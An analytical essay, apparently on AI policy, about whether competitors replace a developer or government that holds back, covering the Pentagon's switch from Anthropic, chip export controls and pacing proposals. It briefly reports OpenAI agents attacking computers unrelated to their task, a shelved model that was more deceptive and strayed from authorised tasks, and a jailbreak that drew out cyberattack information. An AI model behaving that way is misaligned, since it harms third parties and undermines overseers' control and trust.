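OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are Anthropic's exceptions. To enforce the limits, OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, where it controls the safety software, and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal doesn't provide.

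The contract's limits are less absolute than those on the list. It allows use of the models for "all lawful purposes", and it bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so relaxing them later wouldn't weaken the contract's limits. On 2 March it added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

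Bloomberg notes that the weapons terms in OpenAI's first announcement are close to existing Pentagon policy and fall short of the ban Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon had offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's own wording. Anthropic rejected them because it thought the department could set the restrictions aside when it saw fit. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", though it was responding to the first details of the deal.

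If OpenAI's limits hold, the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's services but has not gained the two uses that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's refusal might even have helped by making those limits a public issue that OpenAI had to address. If the limits fail, the refusal changed only whose model does the work. Outsiders may not find out whether the limits hold, because the work is classified.

### How long the switch took

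| Time since 27 February | What had happened |
|---|---|
| A few hours | OpenAI had announced a deal |
| 18 days | The Pentagon expected to need more than a month just to start moving off Claude |
| 9 weeks | Eight companies had agreements for classified networks |
| 6 months | The deadline for dropping Anthropic had passed |
| 6½ months | About 90 percent of the work had moved |
| Just over 7 months | The Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products |

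Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the 18-day estimate in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The wider group of suppliers followed on 1 May. Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* names seven: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the start-up Reflection. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) adds Oracle. Some of the eight had active contracts, while others had only agreed to sign one.

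Google's terms reportedly allow "any lawful government purpose". Nvidia's cover its Nemotron models, not its chips, and include a statement that the models' use will respect civil liberties and constitutional rights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon would negotiate restrictions with every company, but that they had to fit the government's own values. A company with firm limits was bargaining with a buyer that had seven other suppliers.

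Moving the work was much harder than signing the deals. Claude was built into Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of a BBC report. Analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage, then used Claude and other models to help with tasks such as identifying possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play". The timing was also bad, because the United States went to war with Iran the day after Hegseth set his deadline.

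Officials disagree about how slow the switch was. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. The BBC's sources said in early October that the military had used Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous. On either account, the Pentagon missed its own deadline by more than a month.

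The seven-month delay mostly reflects how long it takes to rebuild a large system around a new part, and doesn't show that the replacements were worse. Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. A former senior official remembered concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools, but neither remark is a proper comparison of the models.

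### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic lost a contract worth $200 million. Kahn's article for Fortune put the company's expected revenue for 2026 at $18 billion or more, so even if the whole contract had fallen in that year, it would have made up only about 1 percent. (Its actual revenue turned out to be much higher.)

The larger threat was Hegseth's claim that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all work with the military and had invested in the company. But the formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Investors don't seem to have been put off for long. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion when it raised money in February, and at $965 billion when it later raised $65 billion.

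There's no sign that the dispute slowed frontier AI development, since Anthropic released its strongest models yet in June. Military use of AI probably grew. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and the dispute gave the Pentagon a reason to sign up seven more companies than it might otherwise have wanted. For anyone who hoped Anthropic's refusal would reduce the military's use of AI, the replacement share was probably above 1.

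Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the first designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling still stands.

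The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon believed it had paid for. The Pentagon could use the same argument against OpenAI, which also builds its limits into software it controls, if they disagree about what their contract allows. Other developers now have a reason to hesitate before copying Anthropic's restraint.

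On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Even if Anthropic wins, it will compete with companies whose models the Pentagon has already spent months installing.

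### The project Google left

Maven had lost a supplier before. In September 2017, Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage for Project Maven, the programme behind today's platform. Hundreds of employees signed a letter against the work, and several resigned. In June 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

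The Pentagon therefore had nine months to replace Google. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reports that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in, citing contracts found by the researcher Jack Poulson. Google's exit may have slowed Maven for a while, but by 2026 Maven was important enough that the Pentagon struggled to remove Claude from it.

Google also didn't stay away from military AI. The Intercept (2018) noted that the company hadn't promised to turn down other military AI contracts. In April 2026, hundreds of its employees again wrote to the chief executive, asking him to refuse classified work, and Google signed anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, concludes that employees now seem to have limited leverage. The 2018 protest got Google to leave the project, but it didn't end the project or keep Google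 from joining the companies that replaced Anthropic eight years later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which is built on similar technology but lacks Fable 5's extra safeguards, to a group of trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the first export control on specific AI models. Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

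The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) gives two possible reasons for the concern. Britain's AI safety institute had announced progress on a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told officials that his researchers had used the model to get information useful for cyberattacks. A White House adviser said that Amodei had refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding about a narrow weakness.

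The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *The AI Landscape* (aicentral, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back with a filter that blocks the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, and that customers at first got only half their usual weekly allowance. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

Customers who wanted an equally strong American model in the meantime had few alternatives. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, offered it to only about twenty approved organisations. Google postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro from June to July after testers found problems with its reasoning and coding. Partly by accident, an order aimed at one company therefore had nearly the same effect as a rule covering all the leading American developers.

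Customers who lost access to Fable 5 may have found it easiest to switch to another Claude model. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the suspension. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. If they did, Anthropic would have kept some of the work and lost little revenue. The company still made an operating profit in the second quarter, which included almost all of the suspension.

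### Did customers go to China?

Customers could also use an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off once they have downloaded it. The Chinese company Zhipu released one, GLM-5.2, around the time of the order. Hürriyet Daily News reports that it came close to the best American models on several benchmarks. The founder of a music start-up who had depended on Fable 5 told the newspaper that losing it was a powerful reason to see open models as an alternative.

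The newspaper also gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Between January and June, the combined usage share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent to 33 percent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek took a clear lead.

Most of the fall must have a cause other than customers switching to Chinese models because of the order. The order came on 12 June, but the decline covers the whole period since January. At a steady pace, the share would have fallen by about 4.4 percentage points a month, or nearly 3 points in any 19 days, even without the order. Price is an obvious alternative explanation, since closed models were becoming more expensive to use and open ones are cheap.

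OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. People use it because it makes switching between models easy, so its customers probably switch more readily than a bank that has spent a year building software around Claude. Its figures show shares of usage, which can fall while a company's total usage grows. Shares of revenue can differ from shares of usage. On Vercel, Anthropic still received most of the money after open models had taken over most of the use.

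Daily figures would be a better test. If Anthropic's share fell suddenly on 13 June and recovered in July, while OpenAI's and Google's older models followed their previous trend, the order would be the likely cause. A sudden fall with no recovery would suggest that even a short interruption can drive customers away permanently.

Some buyers seem to have learned a lasting lesson not to rely on one AI developer. Oren Michels, who runs the company Barndoor AI, told Hürriyet Daily News that large companies used to buy from one developer and now no one does. The Pentagon reached the same conclusion after its dispute with Anthropic. Buyers that keep several suppliers ready can absorb the next withdrawal more easily, so stopping one developer may raise the replacement share for whoever is stopped next.

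The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the two models, which could have affected the frontier if those employees were using them for research. Losing access for nineteen days is unlikely to have mattered much, because developers are often several months apart, but losing it for a year could have left Anthropic behind the leading developers.

### OpenAI shelves a model

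In September, OpenAI shelved a model without any outside order. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had failed to meet company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

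OpenAI's restraint gave Google, a close rival, a brief opportunity. Google presented its Gemini 4 Argon model in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the date planned for the shelved model.

How much the decision slowed OpenAI depends on when GPT-6.2 would otherwise have come out. If the company had always planned to release it in November, customers went without one intermediate model for a few weeks, and frontier progress was not delayed. If researchers had to put off other work to fix GPT-6.1's problems, the delay could be longer and show up only in later models. OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases, which is some evidence of a delay beyond those few weeks.

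Shelving a finished model also slows progress less than not training it. OpenAI still has the model and the lessons from building it, and can use both to develop the next one. Anthropic's postponed training run is a bigger sacrifice in this respect, because it gives up weeks of learning as well as sales.

### When a town refuses a data centre

AI companies also need data centres to house their chips. If residents persuade their council to refuse one, the project may end, wait for an appeal or move to another town. A count of refusals doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

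A count of refusals can overstate how much construction was prevented, even when every refusal is final. Suppose a company needs one data centre and applies to three towns because it expects some to refuse. Two refuse and the third agrees. Campaigners can fairly claim two victories, but the company still builds as much as it intended. To find the replacement share, researchers would have to track each company's total capacity, including any it builds abroad, and estimate what it would have built without the refusals.

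The effect of refusing a site depends on whether chips or buildings with enough electricity are scarcer. When TSMC can't make enough chips, those meant for the refused site can go to another building, and the total amount of computing hardly changes. When buildings with enough electricity are scarcer, the refusal leaves chips unused, possibly for years if a new site needs a new power line. Local opposition should therefore slow AI most where the grid is already full and when many towns refuse at once.

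Spending gives no sign that refusals have stopped the building boom. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure still grew steeply in 2026, though it is only one company and might have spent even more if sites had been easier to find. Residents who object to a data centre's noise, or to the water and electricity it uses, get what they want if the project moves fifty miles away, but that achieves almost nothing for a campaigner who hoped to slow AI.

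### Replacing a supplier and matching a lead

In all these cases, the speed of replacement depended on what had to be replaced. The Pentagon found a new supplier in hours, and most Fable 5 customers could return to an older model the same day. Removing Anthropic's products from all military systems took just over seven months. If the best model disappeared for good, its users would have to wait for another developer to match it, which would probably also take months.

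The developer's lead gives a rough estimate of that wait. If Anthropic were four months ahead of everyone else and shut down, the best available model would be four months behind where it would have been. If the others kept up their old pace, the delay would stay at four months. They might make it up by hiring Anthropic's researchers. The delay would grow if they had been relying on Anthropic's models to train their own, or if Anthropic had been improving faster than they were.

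None of the stoppages in 2026 tests this directly, because no leading developer stopped doing research. Anthropic lost one customer in the Pentagon dispute, the June order kept Fable 5 from the public for less than three weeks, and OpenAI went on to a new model within about two months. These cases are good evidence that competitors quickly replace lost sales, but much weaker evidence about how quickly competitors would replace lost progress.

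## What slows a whole field and not just one participant?

OpenAI could replace Anthropic at the Pentagon because what had stopped Anthropic did not apply to OpenAI. A measure slows a whole field only if it also holds back the companies that would otherwise step in. Governments can do this by limiting an input that every developer needs, shrinking the prize for whoever wins, or applying the same rule to all developers.

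### Limiting the supply of chips

A developer can borrow from many lenders and hire its rivals' researchers, but few companies can supply it with advanced chips. TSMC makes nearly all of them, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If either company cut its output, the replacement share would be low because nobody else could make up the difference for years, even if prices rose.

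China's chipmakers show how hard it is to build a substitute. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, notes that ASML doesn't ship these machines to China. The article also cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 26 percent of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's main chip foundry, come out working, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, is also short of the fast memory those chips need.

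The United States exploits this weakness with export controls that restrict which AI chips companies can sell to China. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the site could use, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. China is limited by its chips rather than its electricity, because Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work with the same power. A Chinese site with as much electricity as an American one would therefore have only 40 percent of its computing capacity.

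The controls have kept China short of chips but have held back its models less. According to an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training, which should put them roughly 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, because Chinese developers recover half the gap through distillation, or training on American models' outputs. If each doubling of the computing advantage adds the same amount to the lead, another doubling would add about three months, or half that after distillation.

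Chinese companies also use American chips despite the controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's estimate that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and will have 8.8 million in 2027. More than 40 percent of the increase would come from renting computing power abroad, which organisations barred from buying the chips can still do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million in April 2026, but presents only the order of magnitude with confidence, partly because nobody knows how many chips are smuggled in.

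Over a longer period, the controls give China a reason to replace the chips it can't buy. With Nvidia's best chips off the market, Huawei faces little foreign competition in its huge home market. Chinese regulators have reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) reports that centres using domestic chips can get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by nine months, to early 2027. In December, TechNode reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to handle a substantial part of one model's live traffic, though running a finished model is less demanding than training a new one.

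For now, the shortage probably matters more than the incentive. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* notes that in April much of Huawei's production still relied on parts that TSMC had made before the controls tightened. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so the controls can't explain all of its progress.

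Export controls target one country and don't slow the whole field, however, because manufacturing capacity that no longer serves China goes to other customers, as it did when Nvidia stopped making H200s for China. To slow everyone, governments would have to limit the total number of advanced chips, probably by restricting TSMC's output or ASML's sales. Computing would then cost more for hospitals and banks as well as for AI developers, and every country affected by the shortage would have the same reasons as China to build its own chip factories.

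### Shrinking the prize

A smaller prize discourages rivals and newcomers as much as the firm that leaves, so none of them has a special reason to replace it. In the drug studies, halving expected revenue cut the number of new drugs by 15 to 65 percent.

A tax can shrink the prize, but whether it slows research depends on its design. In the simple contest with a prize of 100, four firms spend a total of 75. If the government takes 40 percent of the prize, the winner keeps 60, and total spending falls to 45. But if firms can deduct their research costs at the same 40 percent rate, and losers get a refund, the tax reduces the cost of research and the value of winning by the same proportion, and the firms still spend 75. A tax meant to slow research would therefore have to fall on revenue, or allow no deduction for research.

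Similarly, in Gan's model of AI labs, a tax that took the same fraction of everything the labs earn would not change their pace, because the winner would still gain as much relative to the others. The labs slow down when the gap between winning and losing narrows. In the model, cutting the prize by two-thirds while leaving the labs' other earnings alone reduces the share of their computing that they use for research from 50 percent to 8 percent. The takeoff then lasts about 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 49 percent. Like the model's other results, these figures are scenarios, not estimates.

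The taxes people have suggested for AI are much milder. In 2025, Amodei told Axios that the government might take about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. This was meant to share the gains, and it would hardly slow the field. At the elasticities in the drug studies, a 3 percent fall in revenue reduces innovation by about 1 to 5 percent. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in a single quarter, and at that rate the company would make up the loss in about a week.

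Liability reduces the prize most for developers whose products do the most harm, which gives them a reason to take more care as well as to slow down. In his November essay, Amodei says AI companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Zvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both think liability can't ensure safety by itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's argument that the agency could already do much more to hold the industry liable.

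Liability's main weakness is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose careless training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion, so to make the developer pay it, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the minor accident. For comparison, Anthropic has about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Courts would have to estimate very small probabilities and then bankrupt or nearly bankrupt companies over accidents that did little harm.

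Governments can also limit sales. If a developer expects regulators to block one model in five, its expected sales fall by about a fifth, and it can recover those sales by building safer models. However, patients and businesses wait longer for models that would have been harmless.

These measures do little to reduce a prize that isn't money. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A government that believes this will pay for AI research even if taxes and lawsuits have made it unprofitable.

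### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

A rule that applies to every developer can slow a whole field without shrinking the prize, because it limits what each of them may do to win it. Amodei proposed a way to establish such a rule in his September essay. He favored slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of research on current models could now greatly reduce the danger.

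The plan has three steps. First, each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two need coordination.

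The step Anthropic could take alone would help others check that a slowdown was happening, but wouldn't slow anything by itself. The legislation Amodei called for in November would slow development directly. Diario TI describes a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop a company from training or releasing a model whose capabilities had passed a set threshold without matching improvements in safety. Under the essay's proposal, a qualified agency would set these thresholds.

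Anthropic has adopted a similar waiting period itself, but for only 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The difference in length roughly indicates how much longer the company will wait when its competitors have to wait too.

Rival developers welcomed the September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right," without endorsing any particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It must have begun work on them before the essay appeared, so the releases don't prove bad faith, but the endorsements brought no visible pause in releases.

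The American and Chinese governments, whose cooperation matters most, were hostile. Trump called the idea that AI might take over the world a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Chinese state media focused on Amodei's wish to keep China behind while everyone else slowed down. China Daily compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Global Times, quoted by the blogger Alberto, called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

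### Would a common rule protect the leaders?

Some American critics also think the plan serves Anthropic. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, so the rules would keep newcomers out. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but points out that the plan would make every company adopt practices that Anthropic already has. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation.

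Amodei's November version would apply only to companies at the frontier, which addresses part of the complaint about small firms. A start-up would be exempt until it caught up with the leaders, but it would then face a barrier that they hadn't faced on their way there.

That barrier may be part of why the rule works. In the simple contest, a higher cost of joining reduced total effort by leaving room for only three firms instead of four. A firm already in the race would then expect to earn 11.1 instead of 6.25. The same rule slows the field and enriches the incumbents, so the critics can be right that incumbents gain, but that doesn't show the danger is an excuse. A government could tax away some of that gain or charge the incumbents for their licences.

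The evaluators are a more serious weakness. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors because the law forces them to. An evaluator paid by the company has a reason to go easy on it, and one who earns a fifth as much as the company's own staff has a reason to apply for a job there. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Zvi adds that developers haven't given evaluators quite the access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Legislation could help by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

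### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended without signing.

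Under the accord described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess these controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everything. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

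Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed, but it might make the race safer if audits led companies to do more safety research. Labs would undo some of that benefit by racing harder in response to the lower danger. When Gan raises the share of computing that every lab uses for safety from 5 percent to 25 percent, the labs' research share rises from 50 percent to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 54 percent. With the same share used for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

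The labs in that example spend nothing on serving customers, which no real company would do, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gan also doesn't measure how well the audits would work. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw could delay a model even though the accord has no speed limit, as OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1.

### Agreeing to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for companies to write a stronger agreement themselves. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for pacing amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs don't mind if each company decides separately to slow down, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", because subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani,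 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

If the courts accept this argument, companies may hold back only one at a time, which is when rivals can most easily replace them. The plaintiffs themselves cite a statement from July in which senior employees of several developers described intense pressure not to slow down alone. But a vague agreement to slow down could also hide an ordinary cartel, so courts have good reason to be suspicious.

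Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that they could begin without one. Both could be right, because a company can admit evaluators on its own but needs its competitors' agreement to set a joint limit on progress. Gan notes that American guidance already lets the authorities weigh the benefits of some research ventures and safety standards against the harm to competition, and suggests treating these differently from agreements on prices or output. A law imposing the limit would be a cleaner solution, since companies can obey it without agreeing with one another.

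Somebody would also have to check that companies obeyed, since each would gain by secretly speeding up. The New Indian Express contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missiles, and the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

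A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress. An evaluator inside the company could look at records of which models its researchers used and when. A determined company could still falsify its records or do the work at a site the evaluator didn't know about, and these checks wouldn't work in a country that refuses to admit evaluators.

### A national rule is also local

An American law could bind every developer in the United States and still leave Chinese developers free. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more, Chinese developers will overtake them.

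If American developers are 6.5 months ahead and a law halves their speed while Chinese developers carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 13 months. Chinese developers then set the frontier, and it advances at its old pace again. The table compares this case with other limits, and with the 13-month lead that American developers might have if they could prevent distillation.

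| How much American developers slow down | Time until China catches up, from 6.5 months behind | Time until China catches up, from 13 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| By a tenth | 65 months | 130 months |
| By a quarter | 26 months | 52 months |
| By half | 13 months | 26 months |
| Full stop | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Longest possible delay to the world's frontier | 6.5 months | 13 months |

However strict the law is, it can't delay the world's frontier by more than American developers' initial lead over Chinese developers. A stricter law only uses up that lead sooner. The replacement share starts at zero, because Chinese developers are doing only what they would have done anyway. Once they catch up, they replace all further American progress that the law prevents.

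The table probably overstates China's speed. Its developers make much of their progress by distilling American models, so they would have less to copy as they caught up. They would then have to advance the frontier with far fewer chips. But a Chinese government that saw a chance to take the lead might spend more, and researchers and investors might leave the United States for countries without a limit.

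This is why Amodei wants to combine pacing with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The controls can't slow the whole field, but they give a national rule more time to work. According to The Indian Express, he hopes a wider lead over the next three to five years would also make it easier to negotiate limits with China. But the same policies give China a reason to distrust any offer to negotiate, and its state media have already shown that distrust.

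Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough for the United States to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead should be, nobody had a clear answer. In tests over the past year, Chinese models have consistently been months behind, yet Americans keep saying China is about to catch up. If the required lead grows whenever the actual one does, the slowdown will never begin. A law could reduce this risk by setting in advance the lead at which the limits would start and the lead at which they would lapse.

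An agreement with China would remove the limit in the table. Amodei suggests starting with safety tests before release and a ban on AI help for biological weapons, then moving to a speed limit on AI that improves itself or even a full pause. The two governments have already taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The early measures are the easiest to accept because they leave the pace of development mostly unchanged. A speed limit would require each country to check what the other was doing in its data centres, and neither has yet agreed to allow this.

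## Is it worth holding back alone if others will carry on?

No law or treaty limits the pace of AI yet, so a developer that slows down today can't count on others to do the same. Neither can an employee who resigns. Both will hear that they are wasting their time because someone else will do the work. That argument has three premises:

1. Someone else is able and willing to do the work.
2. They would do as much of it, as soon and as well.
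3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

If all three are true, a chemist who thinks the liver pill is dangerous does nothing wrong by helping Birch develop it, and she would achieve nothing by refusing.

### When others replace nine-tenths of the work

There isn't always someone else willing and able to carry on, as human cloning shows. Even when there is, they may take a while to catch up. The Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI within hours of dropping Anthropic, but took seven months to switch.

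Holding back can matter even when others make up most of the lost progress. Suppose the liver pill will kill 600 patients a year, and Dogwood's exit would delay it by ten months if nobody filled the gap. If other firms make up 90 percent of the lost progress, the delay is only one month, but that still saves 50 people. If Dogwood has 50 chemists and each resignation has a fiftieth of the effect of the company's exit, a chemist who quits saves one person on average.

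If others replaced 99 percent of Dogwood's work, its exit would save five people, or one for every ten chemists who resigned. Whether that is worth it depends on what the chemists would give up and what they could do instead. Knowing the share that others would replace isn't enough to decide without an estimate of the total harm.

### Does only the outcome matter?

Sometimes others fully replace whoever holds back. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else would do it otherwise. A contract killer could make the same excuse, and few people would accept it. But Glover, who defends judging acts mainly by their consequences, thinks the excuse is very hard to refute for anyone who judges them that way.

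Glover distinguishes the argument that others will carry on anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Each claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. But the villagers go just as hungry, and Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

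This argument works against a researcher who says that one person can't noticeably speed up AI, but not against one who says that someone else would take the job. A bandit who stays at home saves no beans if another bandit takes his place.

Glover's main reply to the scientist is that refusing has side effects. The scientist could look for more useful research, while whoever takes the weapons job might never have done useful research anyway. A refusal on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover admits that these benefits may not be enough if the scientist has little influence, a large family and hardly any chance of another job.

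Other philosophers reject the premise that only the outcome matters. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian writer Solzhenitsyn said that lies might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover suspects that people who follow this principle care too much about keeping their own hands clean, and that others will probably be harmed as a result.

Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, replies that this criticism applies only to people who care more about seeing themselves as virtuous than about what is at stake. Someone may refuse to make chemical weapons just because they don't want to help poison people. They might say "not through me", but those words alone don't show why they are refusing. Williams adds that people who give up a lot by refusing have less room for self-admiration.

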